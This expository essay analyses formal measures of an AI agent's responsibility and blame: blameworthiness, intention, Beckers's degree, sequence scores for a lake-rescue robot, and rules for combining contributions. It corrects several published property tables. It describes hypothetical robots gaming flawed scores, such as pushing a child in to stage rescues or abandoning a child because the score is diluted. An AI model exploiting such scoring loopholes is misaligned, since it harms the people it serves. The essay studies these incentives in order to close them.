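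The impossibility result still applies to blameworthiness. If the first car breaks the law and goes left, the second car's only safe choice is to go left too. But going left has a blameworthiness of 0.98, while going right, which is certain to cause a crash, has a blameworthiness of 0. Blameworthiness therefore satisfies knowledge symmetry but fails the other two axioms. Giving up those two axioms to keep knowledge symmetry is reasonable for an agent that must act on what it knows.

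The result depends on whose probabilities the designer uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several bottles of beer and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. Judged by their own beliefs, neither is very blameworthy. The definition therefore lets the judge use whatever probabilities he or she thinks appropriate, such as those the doctor would have had after reading the warning. Using the agent's own probabilities instead may give it a reason to stay ignorant.

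### Intention

Blameworthiness leaves out what the agent was trying to do. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Someone who pulls the lever to save the five is still fully blameworthy for the one death under the formula above. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention takes the agent's purpose into account.

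The full test holds some consequences of the action fixed and checks whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Suppose the man on the side track will die whatever the agent does. The agent still has a reason to pull the lever, because otherwise the five will die too, so it did not intend his death. If the five will survive whatever the agent does, it has no reason to pull the lever, so it did intend to save them. In general, an agent acts in order to affect a set of variables if fixing them at the values the action would give them makes some alternative at least as good as the action, and no smaller part of the set is enough to do so.

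A single variable can belong to a larger set of this kind. Suppose someone plants a bomb to kill two people, and would plant it to kill either one. He still has a reason to plant it if one of the deaths is already certain, and loses that reason only if both are, so by this definition he intends both. Under a further condition, an agent intends only the best of the results it thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation therefore did not intend the death, even though the surgeon acted in order to affect whether the patient lived.

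The verdict can depend on how the designer describes the situation. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends only the collision, but if a single variable covers both, it intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that the single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

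The robot that takes down a fence does not intend the child's fall, whereas the lake robot intends the child to be in the water. The fence robot acts to shorten its route, and would still take down the fence if the child were going to fall anyway. Penalising only intended harm would therefore stop the lake robot from pushing the child but would not change what the fence robot does.

The test for intention also uses the agent's utilities, so to avoid circularity the designer has to work out what the agent intends before adding a penalty for intending it. Testing for intention may also be slow. Blameworthiness can be computed in time that grows polynomially with the number of possible causal settings and actions. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that determining whether an agent intended an outcome is as hard in general as determining whether its action was an actual cause, a problem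 for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. They think it is manageable in practice because few variables usually matter to an agent's utility.

### Beckers's causal and epistemic conditions

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) proposes a definition of responsibility that AI systems could use in their own decisions. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Beckers assumes that a system running correctly has control over its actions. He mostly argues about how to make the two conditions precise, and he tests earlier definitions on stories about assassins.

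Braham and van Hees define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome but would not without it. When two assassins hit a victim at the same moment, this definition correctly counts both as causes, since either shot is sufficient. Beckers objects that their version covers only direct causes. If the first assassin is slightly faster, so that the victim collapses and the second bullet misses, only the first assassin caused the death. Their framework represents the assassins' strategies but not the bullets' flight, so it can't show that only the first assassin was a cause.

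Letting causes work through a chain of steps fixes that problem but creates another. Suppose the first assassin doesn't shoot and the second kills the victim. The second bullet hit because the first did not, so a chain runs from the first assassin's not shooting to the death, and not shooting counts as a cause. Beckers calls this absurd. To exclude it, he adds the condition that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or any part of it, and he calls the resulting definition counterfactual NESS. Shooting would have killed the victim along part of that chain, so not shooting is no longer a cause.

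Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, handles both of those cases. Beckers argues against it by adapting one of Halpern and Pearl's own examples. A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not fire. The prisoner would have lived only if both A had not loaded the gun and B had fired. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts A's loading as part of a cause, even though the gun A loaded never went off. Counterfactual NESS does not, which Beckers considers the right answer.

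For the epistemic condition, Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent minimised the probability that its own action would cause the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness depends on whether the agent minimised the probability of the outcome. Beckers shows the difference with a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin assigns a probability of 0.6 to his partner turning on the first switch, and he turns on the second. This raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But because of the way the switches connect to the detonators, turning on the second switch causes the explosion only if the first is off, which has a probability of 0.4. Leaving the second switch off would count as a cause if the first is on, which has a probability of 0.6, because one detonator works only when the first is on and the second is off. The assassin therefore minimised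 the probability of being a cause by turning the switch on, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. Beckers concludes that minimising the probability of the outcome has to take priority over minimising the probability of causing it.

The change in an outcome's probability can't be the only consideration. If each member of a ten-person firing squad is certain that the others will fire, no single shot changes the probability of death. Nobody is then responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, which Beckers finds unacceptable. His own epistemic condition holds if some alternative action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

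He also defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 if the agent is not responsible. Otherwise, take the actions that make the outcome least likely, and among them let b be the one least likely to cause it. The degree for action a is

d = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b)] + α × max(0, P(a causes outcome) − P(b causes outcome))

where α sets how much causing counts compared with making the outcome more likely. The assassin who turned on the switch has a degree of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because the second term is 0. A member of the firing squad has a degree of α. Beckers does not fix α, and the formula can exceed 1: a lone gunman who is sure to kill has a degree of 1 + α. To use d as a contribution between 0 and 1, a designer would have to divide it by 1 + α.

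Some experimental evidence supports making the degree of responsibility depend on beliefs. Beckers cites a study by Kirfel and Lagnado of cases in which either of two people's actions would have been enough to cause the outcome. Participants held a person who acted as usual more responsible than one who acted out of character. Beckers's formula gives the same result. If one assassin always shoots and his partner almost never does, the first can expect his own shot to decide whether the victim dies, while the second expects the victim to die anyway.

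### Causing without raising the probability, and the reverse

Hiller and colleagues treat causing an outcome and raising its probability as separate grounds for responsibility, but they measure only the increase in probability. The table applies the published formulas to four cases in which the two grounds agree or conflict, ignoring the cost of acting otherwise.

| Case | Three tree measures | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
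|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes down a fence, with a known 0.1 chance of a fall, and a child falls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (1 + α) |
| The same, but nobody falls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Robot pushes a child whom a wave was certain to sweep in anyway | 0 | 0 | α |
| Robot must lead a child over one of two planks, takes the one with a 0.1 chance of a fall instead of 0.5, and the child falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the planks example, the robot's choice was a cause of the fall but made a fall less likely, and every definition gives 0. That seems right, because the robot did the best it could.

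The wave is the case where only Beckers gives weight to causing the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would reply that an agent is rarely entitled to be certain. They discuss a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway. They accept that the voter has a blameworthiness of 0 for the result if the army was sure to succeed, but they doubt that anyone could be sure of that. If the wave had a probability of 0.95, the push would have a blameworthiness of 0.05, which is still very little for throwing a child into a lake. A robot with something to gain from the push might still do it. The tree measures have this weakness only when the backup cause is a natural process with known chances. In a firing squad, the other members' choices have no probabilities, and each member scores 1 on all three measures because the others might not have fired.

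If nobody falls through the gap in the fence, the robot has raised the probability of harm without causing any. Heitzig and Hiller want such acts to count in full. One of their axioms assigns full responsibility to an agent that fires at a prisoner without knowing that the gun is empty, because whether the gun was loaded is a matter of luck. Beckers assigns that agent a degree of responsibility of 0 because nobody died, though he would allow that the act itself was blameworthy.

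For a judge, this is partly a dispute about what "responsible for an outcome" means, but it also affects what an agent chooses to do. The robot can't know before it acts whether a child will fall, so it might average Beckers's degree over the possible results. For the fence, that gives 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 + α), or 0.01 × (1 + α), because the probability of a fall is counted twice, once in the degree and once in the average. Ten separate fences would then together count for a tenth as much as one certain fall, although the expected number of falls is the same. A designer can avoid this by applying the formula for d before the action and dropping the requirement that the harm has occurred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise expect autonomous agents to rely mostly on the forward-looking parts of their account, above all blameworthiness.

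## Scoring a whole sequence of situations

The measures of contribution apply to one decision at a time. Yun and colleagues instead keep the designer's utilities for single situations and change how the robot combines them. They want a sequence score, σ, under which the robot gains nothing by repeating the cycle of pushing and rescuing.

Yun and colleagues propose three scores and nine properties for judging them, and find that none of the three has all nine. Two of the scores deter the robot from pushing a dry child into the lake, but under those two, later pushes can leave the total unchanged or even improve it. Five of the marks in the published table of properties are wrong. Yun and colleagues score eight histories of the lake robot. The other calculations below, including all the checks on their table, are new.

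### The mean, blame and discounted blame

Let u₀, u₁, …, uₙ be the utilities of the situations in a history, starting with the one the robot begins in. The mean is their ordinary average:

σ_mean = (u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ) / (n + 1)

The blame score averages only the harms. It replaces every positive utility with 0 and divides by K, the number of situations in the history with negative utility:

σ_blame = [min(0, u₁) + … + min(0, uₙ)] / K

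Discounted blame also divides each harm by mᵢ, the number of times that situation has occurred so far, so that a second visit to the water counts for half as much as the first:

σ_disc = [min(0, u₁)/m₁ + … + min(0, uₙ)/mₙ] / K

If a history has no negative situations, both blame scores are 0. Both sums start at u₁, so the robot gets no blame for the situation it starts in. That makes sense if the robot did not bring that situation about, but it matters that K still includes it.

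For the history "water, rescued, water", the mean is (−0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 0.03. Blame counts only the second visit to the water and divides its −0.2 by 2, giving −0.1. Discounted blame halves that again, to −0.05.

| History | Mean | Blame | Discounted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Water, home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Water, rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Water, rescued, water | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
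| Water, rescued, water, rescued | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Water, rescued, water, home | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Water, rescued, water, rescued, water | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

These values match the published ones only if K counts every visit. Yun and colleagues define K as a set, which would count the water once however often the child was in it. The fourth row would then be −0.2 for blame and −0.1 for discounted blame. Blame also stays above −1 only if K counts every visit, since otherwise it would fall by 0.2 with every push.

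Yun and colleagues care most about the comparison between one rescue (third row) and two rescues with a push between them (fifth row). The mean is 0.15 for both sequences, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid the extra push. Blame gives 0 and −0.1, and discounted blame gives 0 and −0.05, so both blame measures favour the single rescue.

### Starting with a dry child

In all the published histories, the child is in the water from the start. The next table instead starts with the child out of the water, a situation with a utility of 0.

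| History | Mean | Blame | Discounted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child stays dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One push and rescue | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Two pushes and rescues | 0.12 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Three pushes and rescues | 0.13 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Ten pushes and rescues | 0.14 | −0.2 | −0.06 |

The mean still rewards pushing, because it divides the totals of equally long histories by the same number and so ranks them as the plain sum does. The tie at 0.15 in the published table comes from comparing a two-moment history with a four-moment one. If the robot could stay with the rescued child for two more moments at 0.5 each, a single rescue would score 0.33.

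Blame deters the first push, because −0.2 is worse than 0. But the average of any number of harms of 0.2 is still 0.2, so once a child has been in the water, the robot can push the child in again without lowering its score. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) calls this property idempotency, meaning that if all the inputs are the same, the result is that common value. It describes idempotency as desirable in a variety of applications, but the property is a serious fault in a score meant to discourage repeated harm.

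Discounted blame is even worse. The second push counts for only 0.1, which lowers the average harm from 0.2 to 0.15. A robot that has accidentally knocked a child in can therefore improve its score by rescuing the child and pushing them in again. This takes longer to appear in histories that start in the water, where the score worsens until the third visit to the water, at −0.056, then rises to −0.054 at the fourth and −0.048 at the sixth. One more round in the published table would have shown the problem.

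Counting the starting situation in K has a similar effect. Pushing a dry child gives a blame score of −0.2, but if the child was already in the water when the robot arrived, a rescue followed by a push gives −0.1. The earlier harm, which the robot may have had nothing to do with, halves the penalty for the push.

### The nine properties

Yun and colleagues explain that non-recovery should stop the robot from making up for bad actions. For most of the other properties, they only briefly paraphrase the formula, so most of the last column is interpretation.

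| Property | What it requires | Behaviour it is meant to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Extending a history never raises its score | The robot cannot make up for a harm with later good deeds |
| Loss conservation | If an extension leaves the score the same or lower, the added part does not have a positive score on its own | The robot is not put off doing something good |
| Redundancy | Repeating a stretch of history changes the score by less than its first occurrence did | The robot has less and less to gain from repeating a cycle |
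| Independence | Situations outside the history do not affect its score | The robot is not rewarded or penalised for things that never happened |
| Decreasing benefits | If two situations in a row raise the score, the second raises it by less | The robot has less and less reason to pile up rewards |
| Increasing losses | As described, if two situations in a row lower the score, the second lowers it by more | The robot has more and more reason to stop doing harm |
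| Zero initialisation | A history with one situation scores 0 | The robot gets no credit or blame for where it starts |
| Value initialisation | A history with one situation scores that situation's utility | The score agrees with the designer's utilities in the simplest case |
| Weak additivity | Adding a situation with utility of 0 or more never lowers the score, and adding one with utility of 0 or less never raises it | The robot cannot improve its score by adding a harm |

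No score can have all nine properties, because zero initialisation and value initialisation conflict whenever a situation has nonzero utility. A designer has to choose between zero initialisation, which suits a score for what the robot brings about, and value initialisation, which suits a score for how well things go.

The formula for increasing losses contradicts its description. It requires that

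(score after the second loss − score after the first) > (score after the first loss − score before it)

Both sides are negative, so the greater one is the smaller loss. Suppose the first situation lowers the score by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The formula becomes −0.1 > −0.3, which is true even though the losses are shrinking. Reversing the inequality would match the description but create two other problems. Losses that start at 0.2 and keep growing would take a score from 0 to below −1, outside the allowed range, by the fifth loss. The reversed property would also conflict with redundancy wherever the child can stay in the water for another moment. If both moments lower the score, redundancy requires the second to count for less than the first, while the reversed property would require it to count for more.

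### Errors in the published table

For eight of the properties, the table below gives the marks that Yun and colleagues published and corrects the five that a counterexample disproves.

| Property | Mean | Blame | Discounted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | No | Yes, should be no | Yes, should be no |
| Loss conservation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundancy | No | No | Yes, should be no |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
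| Decreasing benefits | No | Yes, should be no | Yes, should be no |
| Increasing losses | No | No | No |
| Zero initialisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value initialisation | Yes | No | No |

One counterexample disproves a mark, because these properties must hold for every utility function. For non-recovery, suppose that being in the water has a utility of −1 and going home without a rescue has a utility of −0.1. The history "rescued, water" then gets −1 on both blame scores. Adding "home" raises the score to (−1 − 0.1)/2 = −0.55, even though the robot has done further harm.

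Blame is a mean of harms, so adding any harm smaller than the current average makes the average harm smaller. *Aggregation functions for decision making* classifies every mean as an internal function, meaning its result lies between its smallest and largest inputs. With the lake robot's utilities, blame never rises, so a designer who tested it only on that example would miss the fault. Discounted blame does rise in that example, from −0.2 to −0.15 at the second push.

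Dilution can also make the robot abandon a child. Suppose one child has drowned earlier in the day, with a utility of −1, and a second child then falls in, at the usual −0.2. The blame score is now −1.2/2 = −0.6. Rescuing the second child leaves the score at −0.6, but going home without a rescue, at −0.3, raises it to −1.5/3 = −0.5. A robot that maximises blame or discounted blame will therefore go home, because adding a moderate harm raises its score more when its record is worse.

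The decreasing benefits property fails for the same reason. After a harmless start, harms of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 give blame scores of −1, −0.95 and −0.67. The score rises by 0.05 and then by 0.28, but the property requires the second rise to be smaller. Discounted blame gives the same scores because no situation repeats.

Redundancy fails for discounted blame when no situation has negative utility. Every history then scores 0, so each repetition of a stretch changes the score by 0, whereas redundancy requires the later change to be smaller. Allowing the two changes to be equal would fix this case, but that weaker version still fails with the lake robot's utilities. In histories that start in the water, the score changes by 0.0014 between the third and fourth visits and by 0.0028 between the fourth and fifth.

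The marks for increasing losses are correct under both the printed formula and the description. After a harmless start, utilities of −0.1 and then −1 lower blame by 0.1 and then 0.45, which violates the formula. Utilities of −0.2 and then −0.3 lower it by 0.2 and then 0.05, which violates the description. The mean also violates both.

None of the three scores satisfies weak additivity in general. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when a situation with utility 0.1 follows one with utility 0.5, even though 0.1 is positive. Blame and discounted blame can rise when the robot causes another harm. However, Yun and colleagues define weak additivity relative to a particular utility function. With the lake robot's utilities, the mean and blame satisfy it, but the second push makes discounted blame violate it.

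By these calculations, blame and discounted blame each have three of the nine properties: loss conservation, independence and zero initialisation. The mean has two. Both blame scores satisfy loss conservation automatically, because neither can ever be positive.

### Why non-recovery rules out a reward for rescue

Yun and colleagues define non-recovery using three histories. If history A scores at least as high as history B, then A must also score at least as high as B with anything added to the end. This is equivalent to requiring that extending a history never raises its score. To derive this requirement from the definition, let A and B be the same history. Since A scores at least as high as itself, it must score at least as high as any extension of itself. Conversely, if extensions never raise scores and A scores at least as high as B, then A also scores at least as high as any extension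 of B.

A rescue can never raise the score, because it extends a history that ends with the child in the water. This holds however the child got there, so a robot that rescues a stranger's drowning child gets no more credit than a robot that rescues a child it pushed in.

The robot may still have a reason to rescue the child, because failing to do so can lower its score. If the history starts with the child in the water, the blame score is 0. A rescue leaves it at 0, while going home lowers it to −0.15. Under non-recovery, the designer can therefore penalize a failure to rescue but can't reward a rescue, and has to make sure that every way of leaving the child in the water lowers the score.

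Adding weak additivity makes the restriction much stronger. Let S be any history and w a situation with a utility of 0 or more that can follow it. Then:

- By weak additivity, σ(S followed by w) ≥ σ(S).
- By non-recovery, σ(S followed by w) ≤ σ(S).

The two scores must be equal, so adding w changes nothing. Applying this one situation at a time shows that the robot is indifferent between any two futures without negative situations. It has no reason to take a bored child to the playground (utility 0.9) instead of leaving the child at the window (utility 0.1). The proof doesn't cover the situation the robot starts in, because that situation isn't added to an earlier sequence. It also doesn't show whether a harmless situation could change how much a later harm counts.

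Redundancy is incompatible with those two properties on any map with a cycle in which every situation has a utility of 0 or more. Under those properties, each trip around the cycle leaves the score unchanged, but redundancy requires the first repetition to change the score by more than the second.

Non-recovery is also incompatible with the combination of loss conservation and value initialisation. Under non-recovery, extending a history never raises its score, so by loss conservation the added part can't have a positive score on its own. Any stretch of history that can follow another must then score 0 or less. But value initialisation would give a positive score to a single rescued child.

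The lake problem can be solved without non-recovery. A robot has no reason to push a child in if a rescue raises its score by less than the push lowers it. Suppose each moment with a child in the water lowers the score by 0.2 and each rescue raises it by 0.1. A push followed by a rescue then totals −0.1, which is worse than leaving the child alone, and each further round subtracts another 0.1. A robot that finds a child already in the water still gains 0.1 by rescuing the child. This scoring violates non-recovery, but it removes the incentive to push and still rewards rescue. Non-recovery suits a designer who thinks that nothing done afterwards should reduce the robot's responsibility for a harm. It is too strict for a designer who only wants to stop staged rescues, because it rules out the reward for rescue.

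### Adding up the harms or taking the worst one

A designer who does want non-recovery can get it by not dividing by K. The sum of harms adds the negative utilities after the starting situation, and the worst harm keeps only the lowest of them. Neither score can rise as the history grows. Both also satisfy weak additivity, loss conservation, independence and zero initialisation, as well as decreasing benefits, because they never produce a benefit. Each therefore satisfies six of the nine properties, twice as many as blame.

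The table compares them with blame after a harmless start. In the last two rows, one child drowns, with utility −1, and then a second child falls in.

| What happens | Blame | Sum of harms | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push and rescue | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Two pushes and rescues | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Ten pushes and rescues | −0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| A push, then home without a rescue | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
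| A drowning, then a fall and a rescue | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1 |
| A drowning, then a fall and no rescue | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Scoring a sequence by its worst harm keeps the score within the allowed range and prevents dilution, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid a harm that is no worse than one already in its history. After one push, pushing the same child again or pushing others doesn't change the score. After a drowning, the robot has no reason to rescue the next child. It also has no reason to hurry, since the score is the same whether a child is in the water for one moment or ten.

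The sum of harms counts every push and every moment in the water, so the robot always has a reason to rescue a child and to do it quickly. But the sum has no lower limit, and five moments in the water are enough to take it to −1. The designer could stop it there by using what *Aggregation functions for decision making* calls the bounded sum, min(Σxᵢ, 1), with each harm xᵢ entered as a positive number. The paper points out that the maximum always increases when all its inputs increase, while the bounded sum may not. For example, two harms of 0.6 reach the limit, so raising both to 0.7 makes no difference. Once the robot is at the limit, further harm no longer lowers its score, which is the same fault that scoring by the worst harm has. Hiller and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with rules for combining contributions, several of which either leave the range from 0 to 1 or fail to respond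 properly to an added contribution.

For choosing actions, the range matters less than the lack of response. A robot only has to compare totals, and it can compare −1.2 with −1.5 as easily as −0.12 with −0.15. If the history has a known maximum length, the designer can divide every sum by that length, which keeps the scores between −1 and 0 without changing their order. Unlike the divisor in blame, this one doesn't depend on what the robot does.

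Adding up harms means trading them against each other. Six moments with a wet child, at 0.2 each, count as worse than one drowning at 1, so the robot would accept the drowning to prevent the six soakings. If only the worst harm counted, the robot would never make that trade, however many soakings there were. The sum also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If each moment is split into two shorter ones and the utilities stay the same, the summed harm of a slow rescue doubles, while the worst harm doesn't change. The designer can correct for this by scaling each moment's utility by its length. Deciding how many soakings are as bad as a drowning is harder, because it is a moral judgement that the designer must express as a number.

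The sum of harms is the better default of the two for the lake robot, because every additional harm gives it a reason to stop. The robot is still indifferent among harmless futures, so the designer has to add a separate term for any benefits the robot should pursue.

### A gust of wind and a push

These histories record situations but not actions, so no sequence score, not even the blame score, reflects whether a gust of wind blew a child into the lake or the robot pushed the child in. If the robot then rescues the child, both cases score −0.2 on blame, discounted blame, the sum of harms and the worst harm.

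The robot had no part in the gust, but under some scores the gust also removes its reason not to push the child afterwards. With the sum of harms, a push after the gust still lowers the score by 0.2. With blame or the worst harm, the push doesn't change the score, because the history already contains an equal harm. With discounted blame, it raises the score from −0.2 to −0.15.

Recording who acted would distinguish the push from the gust, but responsibility also depends on what else the robot could have done. Suppose the robot knocks a child into the water while crossing the jetty. The robot could have avoided the harm if another route would have kept the child dry, but not if every route would have led to the same fall. Under independence, the score of a sequence cannot depend on whether a dry crossing was available, because that crossing is not part of the history. A contribution measure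 compares the robot's action with its alternatives, so it can distinguish an avoidable fall from an unavoidable one, as well as the push from the gust. To score responsibility over a whole history, the robot therefore has to combine the contributions of its decisions instead of the utilities of the situations it passed through.

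## Combining the contributions of several decisions

Hiller and colleagues compare four rules for combining an agent's contributions into one responsibility score, R, and prove that only one, the modified product, meets a particular set of axioms. This rule is a sensible way to combine separate risks of a single harm. But if an agent uses it to choose actions, each further wrong adds less to the penalty, so the agent may do two harmful things when it would refuse to do either one alone.

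### Four rules

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the contributions of the agent's n decisions on the path to the outcome. The four rules are:

- Sum: r₁ + … + rₙ
- Average: (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n
- Maximum: the largest of r₁, …, rₙ
- Modified product: 1 − (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rₙ)

The modified product subtracts each decision's contribution from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. Two contributions of 0.9 therefore give a score of 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent risks comes true. With an ordinary product, a second wrong would improve the agent's score by lowering it from 0.9 to 0.81.

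Heitzig and Hiller used the sum for all four of their main measures of backward-looking responsibility. They had already noticed that responsibility scores added up across a group can exceed 100%, so one must either allow such totals or give up additivity, as the later paper does.

### The axioms

Hiller and colleagues define an aggregation function as one whose score stays between 0 and 1, never falls when a contribution rises, and equals the contribution when there is only one decision. They then propose further axioms and test the four rules against these and the 0-to-1 limit, which they include because the sum fails it.

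- Boundedness: the score stays between 0 and 1.
- Strict monotonicity: unless the score is already 1, it rises when the agent adds a decision with a contribution above 0, and also when an existing contribution grows.
- Linearity in each entry: if all contributions but one stay fixed, the score changes in a straight line with the remaining one. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 then costs as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9.
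- Annihilating one: a single contribution of 1 makes the score 1, so other decisions cannot dilute it.
- Neutral zero: adding or removing a decision with a contribution of 0 changes nothing.
- Strong idempotency: repeating the whole list of contributions changes nothing.
- Anonymity: the score depends on the contributions alone, and not on who made which decision or when.
- Reducibility: the score is 0 exactly when every contribution is 0.

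No rule can satisfy both strong idempotency and strict monotonicity. If an agent contributes 0.9 twice, strong idempotency requires a score of 0.9, while strict monotonicity requires a higher one. Hiller and colleagues favor monotonicity and suggest that failing idempotency may be desirable in some cases.

| Property | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
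| A further contribution raises the score | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A larger contribution raises the score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linearity in each entry | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annihilating one | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong idempotency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reducibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This table corrects two marks in the one Hiller and colleagues published. Their table marks the sum as satisfying boundedness, but they state and prove in the text that it fails, and two contributions of 0.9 add up to 1.8. Their table also marks the maximum as failing the neutral zero property, but the maximum of 0.5 and 0 is 0.5. One of their proofs begins with the statement that the average is not linear, but the working that follows shows that it is. With the two corrections, the sum, the average and the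 maximum each have six of the nine properties, and the modified product has eight.

Neither the sum nor the average satisfies the annihilating one, which requires a combined score of 1 whenever any contribution is 1. Contributions of 1 and 0.2 have a sum of 1.2 and an average of 0.6. The average also dilutes contributions, so an agent can lower its score by making harmless decisions. For example, nine harmless decisions after a contribution of 0.9 reduce the score to 0.09.

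### Why only the modified product is left

Hiller and colleagues prove that the modified product is the only aggregation function that satisfies linearity, anonymity, the neutral zero and the annihilating one. The case of two decisions contains the whole idea. Write R(r₁, r₂) for the score that the unknown rule gives to two contributions. By linearity, for any fixed r₂ there are numbers f and g, which may depend on r₂, such that

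R(r₁, r₂) = f + g × r₁

We can find f by setting r₁ = 0, which reduces the right-hand side to f. By the neutral zero, we can remove the decision with a contribution of 0, which leaves a single decision with the score r₂. So f = r₂.

To find g, we set r₁ = 1, which makes the right-hand side r₂ + g. The score must be 1 by the annihilating-one property, so g = 1 − r₂.

Putting both back gives

R(r₁, r₂) = r₂ + (1 − r₂) × r₁ = r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

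which is the modified product.

Longer lists can be handled by adding one decision at a time. Suppose the decisions so far have a score of A, and the next one contributes x. The new score is a straight-line function of x, equal to A when x = 0 and to 1 when x = 1, so it must be A + (1 − A)x. The gap between the new score and 1 is then (1 − A)(1 − x). Each decision multiplies the gap by 1 minus its contribution, as in the formula for the modified product.

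The theorem follows from only two of its four axioms, linearity and the neutral zero. Hiller and colleagues cite anonymity in their proof, but the formula derived without it is already symmetric. The annihilating one follows from the neutral zero and the definition of an aggregation function. To see this, take any list of contributions that contains a 1 and lower all the others to 0. By the neutral zero, the score is that of a single contribution of 1, which is 1. Raising the other contributions again cannot lower the score, and it cannot exceed 1 because scores are bounded.

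### The axiom that is easiest to reject

The neutral zero is hard to give up, since without it an agent may be able to lower its combined responsibility by making harmless decisions. Linearity is much easier to reject. Hiller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one might object to it as very strong and rather technical. The researchers also call it "rather strong" on the web page of the MATH+ project behind the paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Responsibility in Complex Multi-Agent Decision Problems with Uncertainties*. Both times they reply that the modified product would still satisfy more of the axioms than the other rules they considered.

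That reply is correct for their four rules, but other rules do almost as well. The bounded sum, which adds the contributions and stops at 1, has every property in the table that the modified product has, except linearity. So does the rule (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂), which gives two contributions of 0.9 a score of 0.994. A designer who rejects linearity therefore has no reason among these axioms to prefer the modified product to either rule. Little else in the paper depends on linearity, because Hiller and colleagues' results about total scores require only strict monotonicity and reducibility.

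Linearity also has a practical advantage, though they do not make this argument. It saves an agent that maximises expected utility some work, because the agent can plug in the average of an uncertain contribution instead of averaging the possible scores, as long as that contribution is independent of the others. Suppose an agent has already contributed 0.5, and its next decision is equally likely to contribute 0.2 or 0.6. Under the modified product, the possible scores are 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7, and plugging in the average contribution, 0.4, also gives 0.7. Under the bounded sum, the possible scores are 0.7 and 1, which average 0.85, but plugging in 0.4 gives 0.9. This convenience hardly settles what responsibility is.

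The sum is linear too. If a designer keeps linearity and the neutral zero but gives up boundedness and the annihilating one, the score for two decisions must have the form

r₁ + r₂ + c × r₁r₂

for some constant c. The sum has c = 0 and the modified product has c = −1. The choice between them is thus about whether a second wrong should count for less because the agent has already committed a first.

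Boundedness is a weak reason to choose −1, because the designer can divide every sum by the largest possible number of decisions, N, as with the sum of harms. Hiller and colleagues reject the average, and other ways of normalising the sum, because adding a small contribution can lower the score, but that objection does not apply to a fixed divisor. Dividing by N breaks the convention that a single decision's score equals its contribution, but the designer can undo the effect by giving the score N times the weight.

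### A machine operator who ignores warnings

Hiller and colleagues illustrate the modified product with a large machine that displays a warning to its operator. The operator can repair the machine or continue using it, and continuing breaks it irreversibly with probability 0.9. If the machine survives, the operator faces the same choice at a second warning. At a third and last warning, continuing is certain to break it. A repair always contributes 0, while continuing contributes 0.9 at each of the first two warnings and 1 at the last.

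The last column of the table has their results. The columns for the other three rules are new calculations.

| What happens | Contributions | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at the first warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One warning ignored, machine breaks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One warning ignored, then repair | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
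| Two warnings ignored, machine breaks | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Two warnings ignored, then repair | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| All three warnings ignored | 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

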